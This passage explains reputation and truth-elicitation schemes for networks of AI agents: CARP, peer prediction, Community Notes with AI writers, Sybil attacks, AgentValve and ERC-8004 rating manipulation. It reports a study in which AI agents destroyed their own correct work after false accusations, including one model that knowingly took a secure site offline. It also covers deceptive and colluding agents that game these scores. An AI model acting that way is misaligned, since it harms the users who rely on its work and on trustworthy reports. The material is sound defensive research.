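Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a mechanism called CARP for markets where nobody can. In their simulation, AI merchants write their own product listings and often invent features. The platform sees only the rate of customer complaints, and 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. CARP ignores complaints up to a rate of 7.5% and penalises only the excess:

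penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

Here c sets the overall severity, and reputation runs from 0 to 1. A merchant with a reputation of 1 therefore loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess as a merchant with a reputation of 0. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine trusted merchants' claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under a beta score, which makes no allowance for mistaken complaints.

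This allowance would help an honest agent that receives occasional unfair complaints, but not one facing a coordinated campaign. If the rival haulier's ten assistants all complained about the witness's assistant, they could push its complaint rate far above 7.5%, and CARP would treat the excess as evidence of lying. The harm would be greater if the assistant had a good reputation. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work.

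A good record can also give an agent too much influence over a group's decision. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, studied groups of AI agents that answer the same question and combine their answers. Three dishonest agents with strong enough records can outvote seven honest ones. MiniRep reduces an agent's weight when its current answer looks wrong or suspicious, whatever its record, and limits the combined weight of agents built on the same model. On mathematics problems with dishonest agents present, it was right 62% of the time, against 54% for the best of seven alternatives, which included the beta score and EigenTrust. A trusted member's accusation needs checking for the same reason, although the study tested answers to a shared question.

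RepVote and EscRepVote add up accusations, but accusations, like reports, may not be independent. In the marketing simulation, some bad agents privately asked others to accuse a third agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) studied a related problem in a simulation where AI agents voted on what to accept into a shared knowledge base. Hiding the agents' votes from one another improved precision by more than eight percentage points, which was more than the combined gain from weighting votes by reputation and letting agents discuss them. A network could similarly keep accusations secret until the verifier has ruled on them, although this wouldn't stop agents from coordinating their accusations in private.

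### When an accusation needs no ban

A false accusation can do harm even in a network that never bans anyone, because the accused agent may believe it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI models 365 tasks in which the agent's work was already correct. The agent then received a message blaming that work for a problem elsewhere. It had evidence supporting its work but couldn't access the information needed to confirm whether the work was at fault, so it should have left the work alone and asked for that information.

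The agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, and in 60% with the least resistant, MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, the message blamed a website's certificate settings for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the settings would take the secure site offline, but removed them anyway. Stronger models often damaged the original work after finding the evidence that supported it, so giving an agent better evidence may not be enough.

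The rival haulier could exploit this by telling the witness's assistant that its closure report had stranded an ambulance. If the assistant then withdrew its correct report, the haulage firm's lorries would drive to a closed bridge, and the withdrawal would carry the assistant's own signature.

Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check independently. Across two models, this reduced the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. Software that blocked irreversible changes until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed the change again, reduced it to 12%. Every accusation in these tests was false, so the results don't show whether the same safeguards would make an agent slow to correct a real mistake. For a disputed closure, the assistant could leave its report in place, mark it as disputed and ask someone to look at the camera.

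## Judging reports by agreement when the truth cannot be looked up

The haulage firm may want to know whether last night's detour was easy to drive in a heavy lorry, which no camera or public record will settle. It could ask several drivers, or the AI assistants in their cabs, and pay the ones whose answers match. But people paid for matching answers will start to guess what the others will say.

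Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show this with an example about product reviews, and their numbers work just as well for detours. Suppose half of all detours are good and half are bad. A good one gives 85% of drivers an easy trip and a bad one gives 45% of drivers an easy trip, so 65% of all trips are easy. A driver who has just had a hard trip should lower her estimate that the detour is good from 50% to about 21%. Even so, the chance that the next driver has an easy trip is:

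0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 = 0.54

If the firm pays a driver for matching the next driver's report, she earns more by saying that the trip was easy, even when it was hard. The firm then never hears about the hard trips, which it most needs to know about.

### Paying for a good forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's remedy is peer prediction. The firm uses the driver's report to forecast what another driver will say, and pays her according to how good the forecast turns out to be. If she says "hard", the forecast gives the other driver a 54% chance of saying "easy". If she says "easy", it gives 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other driver's actual answer. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. After a hard trip, she can expect:

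Saying "hard": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

Saying "easy": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

So she does better by telling the truth, as she also does after an easy trip. She doesn't have to do the sums herself, as long as she trusts the firm to do them properly. The firm can add a constant to every score so that nobody owes money, and multiply the scores to make careful observation worth the effort.

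All this assumes that the other driver is honest. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone, but it isn't the only one. If every driver says "easy" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, while honest drivers average about −0.63. A driver who alone switched to "hard" would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to start telling the truth. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that this problem is unavoidable when two raters give yes-or-no answers about a single item and report nothing else.

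The firm also has to know how common good detours are and how often each kind gives an easy trip, and the drivers have to accept its figures. A driver who has heard that workers resurfaced the road yesterday knows something the forecast leaves out, and may adjust her answer to compensate. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest letting raters report such knowledge separately, ideally before they try what they are rating.

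### Subtracting the agreement anyone could get

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make blind agreement worthless, which is to ask about several items. The firm pays two drivers for agreeing about the same detour, then subtracts a charge for agreeing about different ones:

payment = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

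For the second part, the firm compares one driver's answer about a detour only she drove with the other driver's answer about a detour only he drove. Because the answers are about different detours, any match must come from the drivers' habits.

An example from Shnayder and colleagues supplies the numbers. Two honest drivers answer the question "was the detour easy?" about 100 detours. Both say yes on 40, both say no on 30, and they disagree on the other 30. They therefore agree 70% of the time. Each says yes 55% of the time, so on different detours they would agree 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% of the time. The table shows their average payment and what other strategies would earn:

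| What the two drivers do | Agreement, same detour | Agreement, different detours | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, one always says yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, one reverses every answer | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |

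Always saying yes earns nothing, because the answers match just as often on different detours as on the same one. In the last row, two drivers who both swap yes and no earn as much as two honest ones, but they have no reason to prefer swapping, and a driver who swaps would lose if paired with an honest partner.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everybody makes an effort and reports honestly. They also show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that each item has one trusted rater. The firm doesn't need to know who that rater is.

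The payment gets small when one answer is rare. For two raters who are each right with probability p, the average works out at:

payment = 2 × (2p − 1)² × P(yes) × P(no)

Raters who are right 90% of the time earn 0.32 on a question whose true answer is yes half the time. When the question is whether a bridge is closed, they earn 0.12 if bridges are closed one morning in ten, and 0.013 if bridges are closed one morning in a hundred. In that last case, the firm would have to multiply the payments a great deal to get anyone to look.

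Questions with more than two possible answers need another adjustment. Two drivers who give a detour four and five stars mostly agree, but a test for exact matches treats their ratings as no closer than one and five stars. Shnayder and colleagues therefore also reward pairs of different answers that occur together more often than expected by chance. They found that students' grades for one another's work on a large online course platform needed this adjustment.

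### Agreeing about the wrong thing

These schemes assume that raters care only about the payment, but the rival haulier would give up a small fee to send the firm's lorries down a bad road. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser point out that the designer can make payments large enough to outweigh any outside interest up to a chosen size, but the firm would have to guess how much the rival stands to gain.

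Raters who talk to each other are a bigger problem. Suppose two drivers agree to say yes whenever the road has an even number. They will always match on the same detour and match about half the time on different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is more than twice the honest payment, even though neither driver has checked the road. Shnayder and colleagues credit the general point to Gao and colleagues, who suggest checking a random fraction of answers against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know whom the system compares them with.

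Copies of one AI model can do the same thing without any plan, because they tend to misread the same photographs in the same way. The formula rewards a shared mistake about one road as much as a shared observation. Two copies that always give identical answers, with 55% of them yes, would earn 0.495. The firm would pay them two and a half times as much as two honest drivers, however bad the model was.

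Different models can also behave a little like copies, as the correlations among AI judges suggested. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but no way of counting votes could pick it out. A buyer also cannot always tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

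Agreement between different models still provides some evidence that an answer is correct. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), answers from two large models by other developers predicted Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes better than 100 repeated answers from Qwen itself, at about a twentieth of the cost. A typical pair of other models did not do significantly better than the repeated answers, so the choice of models matters. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and Han (2025) use judges built from different base models and reward them for agreement.

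### Peer prediction with language models

Drivers' yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but AI agents often write several paragraphs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended peer prediction to such answers by using a small language model as the forecaster. The forecaster estimates how likely agent B's answer is, first without seeing agent A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is the improvement:

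score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Peer prediction does not require anyone to know the right answer, and the forecaster can be much weaker than the agents. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the forecaster had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

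A weak forecaster can be an advantage. Qiu and colleagues compare it to a juror who can't understand a case alone and must rely on a witness. A truthful witness helps this juror a lot and a lying one does a lot of damage, so the two witnesses' scores are further apart. A juror who already understands the case learns little from either. When Qiu and colleagues used AI judges in the ordinary way, the judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

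The results are much weaker on individual questions. Qiu and colleagues ran an honest and a deceptive version of the same model on each question and checked which scored higher. The honest one won between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on which models they paired, where chance would give 50%. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where topics with better scores tended to have worse answers. A report about a road seems closer to general knowledge than to mathematics, so the haulage firm should be wary of such scores.

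Collusion is also a problem. In groups of four agents with a 7-billion-parameter forecaster, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest agents, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller forecaster, honest agents still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. Qiu and colleagues say their proofs cover only agents who deceive alone.

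Two other studies are encouraging within limits. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked an AI model how much information two answers shared instead of which was better. When an adversary manipulated the answers, the scores kept an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while other approaches could fall towards chance. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents marked one another's answers to a test of common misconceptions. These marks correlated with accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for the marks that agents gave themselves. However, the models may have been trained on those questions, which could make them look like better judges than they are.

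### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, doesn't pay anyone. It requires agreement between people who tend to disagree. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

On X, a contributor who thinks a post is misleading can write a note of up to 280 characters, which must include a link to a source, according to X's developer documentation. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can give reasons, such as poor sourcing. At first the note is marked "needs more ratings" and only contributors see it. If enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post.

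Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. Only 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% had "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Yet about 60% of all individual ratings were "helpful", so many notes had supporters.

When the programme began in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a simple majority decided which notes were published, so whichever side turned up in larger numbers could publish what it liked. X, then called Twitter, replaced that rule in March 2022, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents.

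### How the score works

The software gives each rating a value, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings that contributors have given:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for someone who likes most notes, so a generous rater's praise counts for less. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, and when a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The software infers these viewpoints only from who liked which notes, and places every rater and every note on a single line.

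The note term is what remains after the model accounts for everything else. A note qualifies as helpful if this term exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, the raters are neither generous nor strict, and they have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. If both sides rate a note 1, its note term is 0.8 and its viewpoint is 0. If one side rates it 1 and the other rates it 0, solving the two equations gives a note term of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5:

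Supporters: 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

Opponents: 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

This note falls short. If the other side never rates it, there is only one equation, and the note term and viewpoint could be any two numbers that add up to 0.8. The software picks a pair by penalizing large values. If the penalty is five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoint, the best split is 0.13 for the note term and 0.67 for the viewpoint, so the note again falls short.

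| Who rates the note | Average rating | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, all helpful | 1.0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| One side helpful, the other not | 0.5 | 0.30 | No |
| One side only, all helpful | 1.0 | 0.13 | No |

The first and last notes have the same perfect average. Another thousand supporters from the same side would leave the last note at about 0.13, because their viewpoint already accounts for their ratings in the model.

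A note that both sides find helpful can still be wrong, since people who disagree about politics may share a mistaken belief about chemistry. The method also needs raters who consistently disagree. Drivers don't split into opposing sides over whether a bridge is closed, so for the bridge report the formula would reduce to an average rating adjusted for generous raters. It would be more useful for a question such as whether lorries should use a village street, on which hauliers and residents reliably disagree.

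### Earning the right to write

Anyone who joins can rate notes, but contributors start with a Rating Impact of zero and need at least five before they can write notes. According to Social Media Today, the score goes up when a contributor rates a note that has no status yet and the rating helps identify it as helpful or not helpful. When Twitter introduced the scheme, it said that contributors who repeatedly wrote unhelpful notes would lose points and could be temporarily locked out of writing.

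Rating Impact rewards agreement with an outcome that other raters decide, so it brings back some of the trouble with the drivers. A newcomer who is eager to write notes may rate them according to how she expects them to end up. She can't rely only on guessing what her own side will say, because a note needs support from the other side too. But she could still pick the most obvious notes and reach five without showing much judgement.

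### AI note writers

On 1 July 2025, X announced that anyone could build an AI note writer for Community Notes (The Week, 2025), and the first one started on 2 September. People still rate the notes, and X labels the AI-written ones. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

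A new AI writer first has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent practice notes:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
- A program that looks for harassment and abuse must clear at least 98%.
- Another program predicts whether people will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% must beat the bottom fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

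None of these checks tests whether the notes are true. Of the 65 accounts that started, 32 published notes for people to rate.

After that, the number of notes an AI may write each day depends on its hit rate, which is helpful notes minus unhelpful notes, divided by total notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Among human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI that did no better would be limited to about five notes a day. If eight of an AI writer's last ten notes with a verdict were unhelpful, the limit drops to two notes a day.

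The Community Writer, which SpaceXAI runs itself under the same rules, is by far the most prolific AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. The daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

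The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, the company's AI model, to research and draft notes. Other models then try to reject the drafts. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages to check whether a source contains the image that a note attributes to it. After publication, a program monitors the ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

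Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that 29% of the ratings given to Community Writer notes went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17% for the programme's top writers. Among notes with enough ratings for a fair comparison, the Community Writer also had the highest share of helpful ones, though its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant. In an outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues, they found that it was slower than human writers but better than the human average after adjusting for how many people saw each note.

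"Better" here means that raters found the notes more helpful. SpaceXAI trains the Community Writer on past ratings, so it learns what persuades people on both sides, which only partly overlaps with what is true. The raters are a useful check as long as they judge for themselves. A contributor who asked Grok whether a Grok-written note was right would add very little to that check.

Raters also have limited time. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be rated helpful, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer. X has since involved raters in writing notes. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

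### Accurate, but often late

The best evidence on accuracy covers only notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that Allen and colleagues examined notes on this subject and found 97% entirely accurate. The Allen study appeared in 2024, before the AI writers arrived, so it doesn't show how accurate their notes are.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues also cite two studies of how notes change what people share. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post.

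The problem is the delay before a note appears. AI writers choose posts from lists that X compiles when users ask for a note or question a claim. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it reached the longest list, and ten hours old when it reached the shortest, which contains the posts with the most requests. Someone then had to write a note, and at least ten people had to rate it. AI has helped with the writing, and the Community Writer proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. Like a panel's ruling on a bond, the verdict would come too late for the dispatcher, but the firm could still use it to update the sender's record.

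### Coordinated ratings

Since a note needs support from both sides, an attacker might use accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack on X's historical data. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. They also found rare cases in which a "not helpful" rating would raise a note's score.

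They tested only the core formula, so the figure doesn't measure how often an attack on the real system would succeed. X's full system also checks for groups of accounts that rate together, and holds back some notes provisionally rated helpful while it collects more ratings. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, say that X has since deployed defences against this attack.

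Coordinated raters can also block good notes by withholding support. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated a group that rated helpful notes as unhelpful whenever the notes had a particular slant. Once the group made up about 20% of all raters, none of the targeted notes passed, while other notes were unaffected. That is a lot of raters to recruit on a platform as large as X, but the system's rule helps the attackers, because a note fails if it loses one side's support.

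This kind of attack reduces the number of published notes with the targeted slant. Outsiders can watch for that drop because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Selvam and colleagues used the same public data to find the weakness, and an attacker could do the same.

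## Fake identities and coordinated vouching

Coordinated ratings are easiest to organise when one person controls all the accounts. The rival haulier could have its ten AI assistants praise one another or all report the same closure. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this tactic its name. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many and so gains influence that the system's designers meant to divide among independent participants.

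Fake identities threaten any safeguard that counts participants. In the Byzantine generals problem with unsigned messages, a group of seven can tolerate two traitors, so six loyal generals can cope with one. But if that traitor joins under three names, the group appears to have nine members, including three traitors, and it would need at least ten to tolerate three. Yu, who worked on an early defence called SybilGuard, similarly warns about attackers who hold more than a third of a network's identities.

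### Why strangers can't prove they are separate

Suppose two unfamiliar agents contact the haulage firm, and the firm wants to know whether the same person runs both. It can ask an authority that has checked them, test them itself, or rely on what other agents say. Douceur shows that the last two methods don't work in a large network without such an authority.

A test for fake identities has to require something that one participant couldn't do for two identities. The firm might give each new identity one minute to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer the full minute. An attacker with 50 times as much computing power can then pass as 50 agents. If the firm tests identities one after another, even an ordinary computer can pass as any number of agents, because it is free again after each puzzle. To prevent this, the firm would have to test every identity at the same time, including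 those it had already accepted.

It could instead ask each identity to store a large file of random data, and check now and then that the file is still there. This would eventually expose an attacker who had accepted more files than it had room for. But the files would have to fill most of each agent's storage, leaving honest agents little room for their work.

Relying on other agents to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If the firm accepts anyone whom three accepted agents vouch for, three dishonest agents can bring in as many fakes as they like. An attacker with one ordinary computer and no accomplices can also get in under many names if the honest agents run their tests at different times. With 300 honest agents, the attacker could take three agents' tests under one name, then three other agents' tests under a second name, and so on until it had 100 names, each with three honest vouchers.

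Douceur concludes that only a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks, except under conditions that no large network meets, such as all participants having nearly equal resources and all identities being tested at the same time. This authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign them, and can lose its protection if those organisations change how they do so.

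### Why one score for everybody fails

A network could accept that some fakes will get in and try to limit what they gain, which Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, call Sybil tolerance. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, worked out which reputation scores can achieve it. They proved that no symmetric score, meaning one that would stay the same if the agents were renamed, resists Sybil attacks, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same number. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, names the standard form of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, as one that fails.

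To see why, imagine a network of 50 agents in which the bus company has the highest score and the rival haulier one of the lowest. The haulier creates 50 fakes, one for each member, and has them rate one another exactly as the real members do. The fake bus company now has the same place in the copy as the real one has in the original, so a symmetric formula must give them the same score, and the haulier controls an agent tied for first place. A more complex formula can't prevent this, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes the real half of the network from the copy.

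Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric scores, which measure trust outward from a chosen agent, resist the attack. If the haulage firm starts from itself and follows links to agents it trusts, then to agents they trust, it reaches the copied network only if the haulier behind it links to it, since no other real agent has vouched for anyone in it. Any trust that reaches the copy must therefore pass through the links that real agents have given the haulier. As long as trust can't grow along those links, no fake can score higher than the haulier could have scored alone.

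Choosing a starting agent isn't enough. EigenTrust starts from pre-trusted agents, but it raises an agent's score each time trust passes through, so an agent can gain by sending trust to a fake that sends it back. In the earlier example with the haulage firm, the bus company and the courier, one such fake would raise the courier's score from 0.22 to 0.32 and put it in first place.

### Limiting the flow of trust

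One score that does work treats trust like water in pipes. Each agent sets a limit on how much trust it extends to another, and the score is the most that can flow from the starting agent to the agent in question. Suppose the limits are sums of money that each agent is willing to put at risk:

| From | To | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage firm | Bus company | £50 |
| Haulage firm | Courier | £30 |
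| Bus company | Witness's assistant | £25 |
| Bus company | Rival's agent 1 | £10 |
| Courier | Rival's agent 2 | £10 |
| Each of the rival's agents | Each of its other agents | £1,000 |

At most £20 can flow from the firm to the rival's agent 7, half through the bus company and agent 1, and half through the courier and agent 2. The £1,000 limits make no difference because only £20 can get in. The two £10 links form a cut, a set of links whose removal would separate the rival's agents from all the others, and no flow can exceed the total capacity of a cut. The rival could add 10,000 fakes without raising the £20 maximum. To raise it, the rival would have to persuade the bus company, the courier or another honest agent to extend more trust.

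But if the firm calculates a separate score for each agent, each of the 10,000 fakes scores 20, and together they could still dominate a vote. To cap their combined influence, the firm has to make the fakes share the flow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes several earlier systems that share capacity this way, including SumUp, which applied the method to voting. If each link in the example could carry only one vote, the rival's ten assistants would have two votes in total when they all reported a closure.

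### AgentValve: a cap on payments

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, applies the same idea to AI agents that choose and pay service providers without human review. Before the firm's agent can pay, software must find one or more routes through the network with enough capacity for the whole amount. A program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) checks the routes, transfers the money and reserves that amount on every link they use.

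Suppose the firm pays £8 to the rival's agent 7 through the bus company. The bus company's link to the rival now has £2 left, and the courier's still has £10. Other honest agents that pay the rival's agents must use the same two links, so all the honest agents together can never have more than £20 at risk with the rival at one time.

When the job is finished, the payer gives feedback:

- **Good:** the program releases the reservation and creates a new £8 link from the firm directly to agent 7.
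- **Neutral, or none before the deadline:** the program releases the reservation.
- **Bad:** the program permanently removes £8 from every link on the route.

After bad feedback, the bus company can route only £2 to the rival. The firm's limit for the bus company also falls, from £50 to £42, because the bus company trusted a bad provider.

A new provider has no links, so it can buy its first one by paying a nonrefundable fee. In return, one of the agents that the network trusts from the start extends it trust equal to the fee. Splitting a £5 fee among 100 fake identities gives each of them 5p of trust.

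Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler policies, which based spending limits on the number or value of positive ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake identities. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the capacity of the cut. That result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. A payment over a single direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, which would be a lot for a service that charges a few cents.

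The rival could also pose as a buyer, hire an honest agent and leave bad feedback to destroy links between other honest agents. To use those links, it must first earn trust by paying honest agents, and AgentValve limits the length of each route. With a maximum of six links, every £1 the rival has paid to honest agents can destroy at most £5 of capacity between them. Some of that £1 may be refunded, so the attack could cost less than it seems. The rival can also tie up capacity repeatedly by withholding feedback until the deadline.

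AgentValve's cap applies to the money at risk at one moment, so losses can keep adding up until someone notices the fraud. A drone operator that sends an old photograph instead of flying to the bridge will get good feedback if the firm doesn't notice. The reservation is then free for another fake job, and the operator has also gained a new link.

### What the limits cost honest newcomers

A limit on links can't distinguish a fake from an honest agent that few others know. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 participants and only 1,628 links. They then tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between randomly chosen pairs. A route existed for every pair, but in 44 cases the links couldn't carry the full amount, however many routes the payment used. With at most four routes of six links each, only 41 payments went through.

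Denser networks admit more payments. In a simulated market of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the same limits admitted 85% of payments, and looser limits admitted all of them. These results don't cover newcomers, whose difficulty is that they have no links.

Prost cites work by Friedman and Resnick showing that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable where people can easily replace their identities. The exception they found is a system that gives each person one free pseudonym that can't be replaced. Prost notes that many methods for detecting fakes assume that honest agents are well connected and that fakes have few links to them. Attackers can defeat some of these methods from the thinly connected edge of a network, where honest newcomers usually are too.

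The witness at the bridge has no links to the haulage firm. Reports from three reliable, independent witnesses would make a closure almost certain, but if nobody has vouched for them, a flow limit gives them no votes. The firm could still check the traffic camera when unknown witnesses report a closure, which would take little effort even if the rival was behind all three reports.

### The ERC-8004 registries

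The fullest field evidence on open reputation systems for AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries in which anyone can list an agent. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent. Its Reputation Registry lets anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator rate the agent with a number and optional labels. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not confirmed to be running on any of the main networks during the study period.

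Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every event in the first two registries on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their data run from the launch on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
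| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. One description of a trading agent accounted for 49,187 of them, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

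The ratings are also hard to compare because reviewers used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even among ratings with the label "review", some seem to be out of 5 and others out of 100, so their average has no clear meaning.

### Why manipulation is so cheap

The registry's summary function averages ratings and accepts almost any number, so one extreme rating can move a score to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

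Capping ratings at 100 would stop this, but most agents have so few ratings that an attacker hardly needs extreme values. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, the number of perfect ratings needed to reach a target t is:

ratings needed = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent whose four ratings average 88 needs 4 × 2 / 10 = 0.8 perfect ratings to reach an average of 90, so one is enough. The median agent on each chain also needed only one, so the median cost of manipulation was the fee for posting one rating, which ranged from $0.0027 to $0.055.

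Among the agents on Base that Xiong and colleagues could match to payments, the median had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of the attack, but still a small amount to gain. The study didn't measure whether anybody had lost money by relying on a false score.

Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by creating another blockchain address and posting the rating from there. Reviewers can attach proof of a payment or a reference to a task, but the registry doesn't require or verify either. On Base, Xiong and colleagues searched for any payment by each reviewer of the kind used by x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for individual requests, and found none for 93.8% of reviewers. Missing evidence doesn't prove that a rating is fake, because the reviewer may have used a free service or paid in another way.

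### Following the first payment

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's money came from. A new blockchain address usually needs to receive some currency before it can pay fees, and the ledger records which address first sent it currency. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, the method puts B and C in the same group. It also groups reviewers on different blockchains if the same address funded them.

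Two reviewers who share a funder may still be different people. A cryptocurrency exchange may send the first funds to thousands of customers who have never met, and a company may set up addresses for its staff. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding by smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because many unrelated people may use the same one, but an exchange can also send money from an ordinary address. The researchers call the groups candidates for coordination and give no false-positive rate, so the range of 59% to 91% is better read as the share of reviewers who are suspected, not proven, to be fake. The 59% figure comes from only 76 reviewers, 45 of whom the method flagged.

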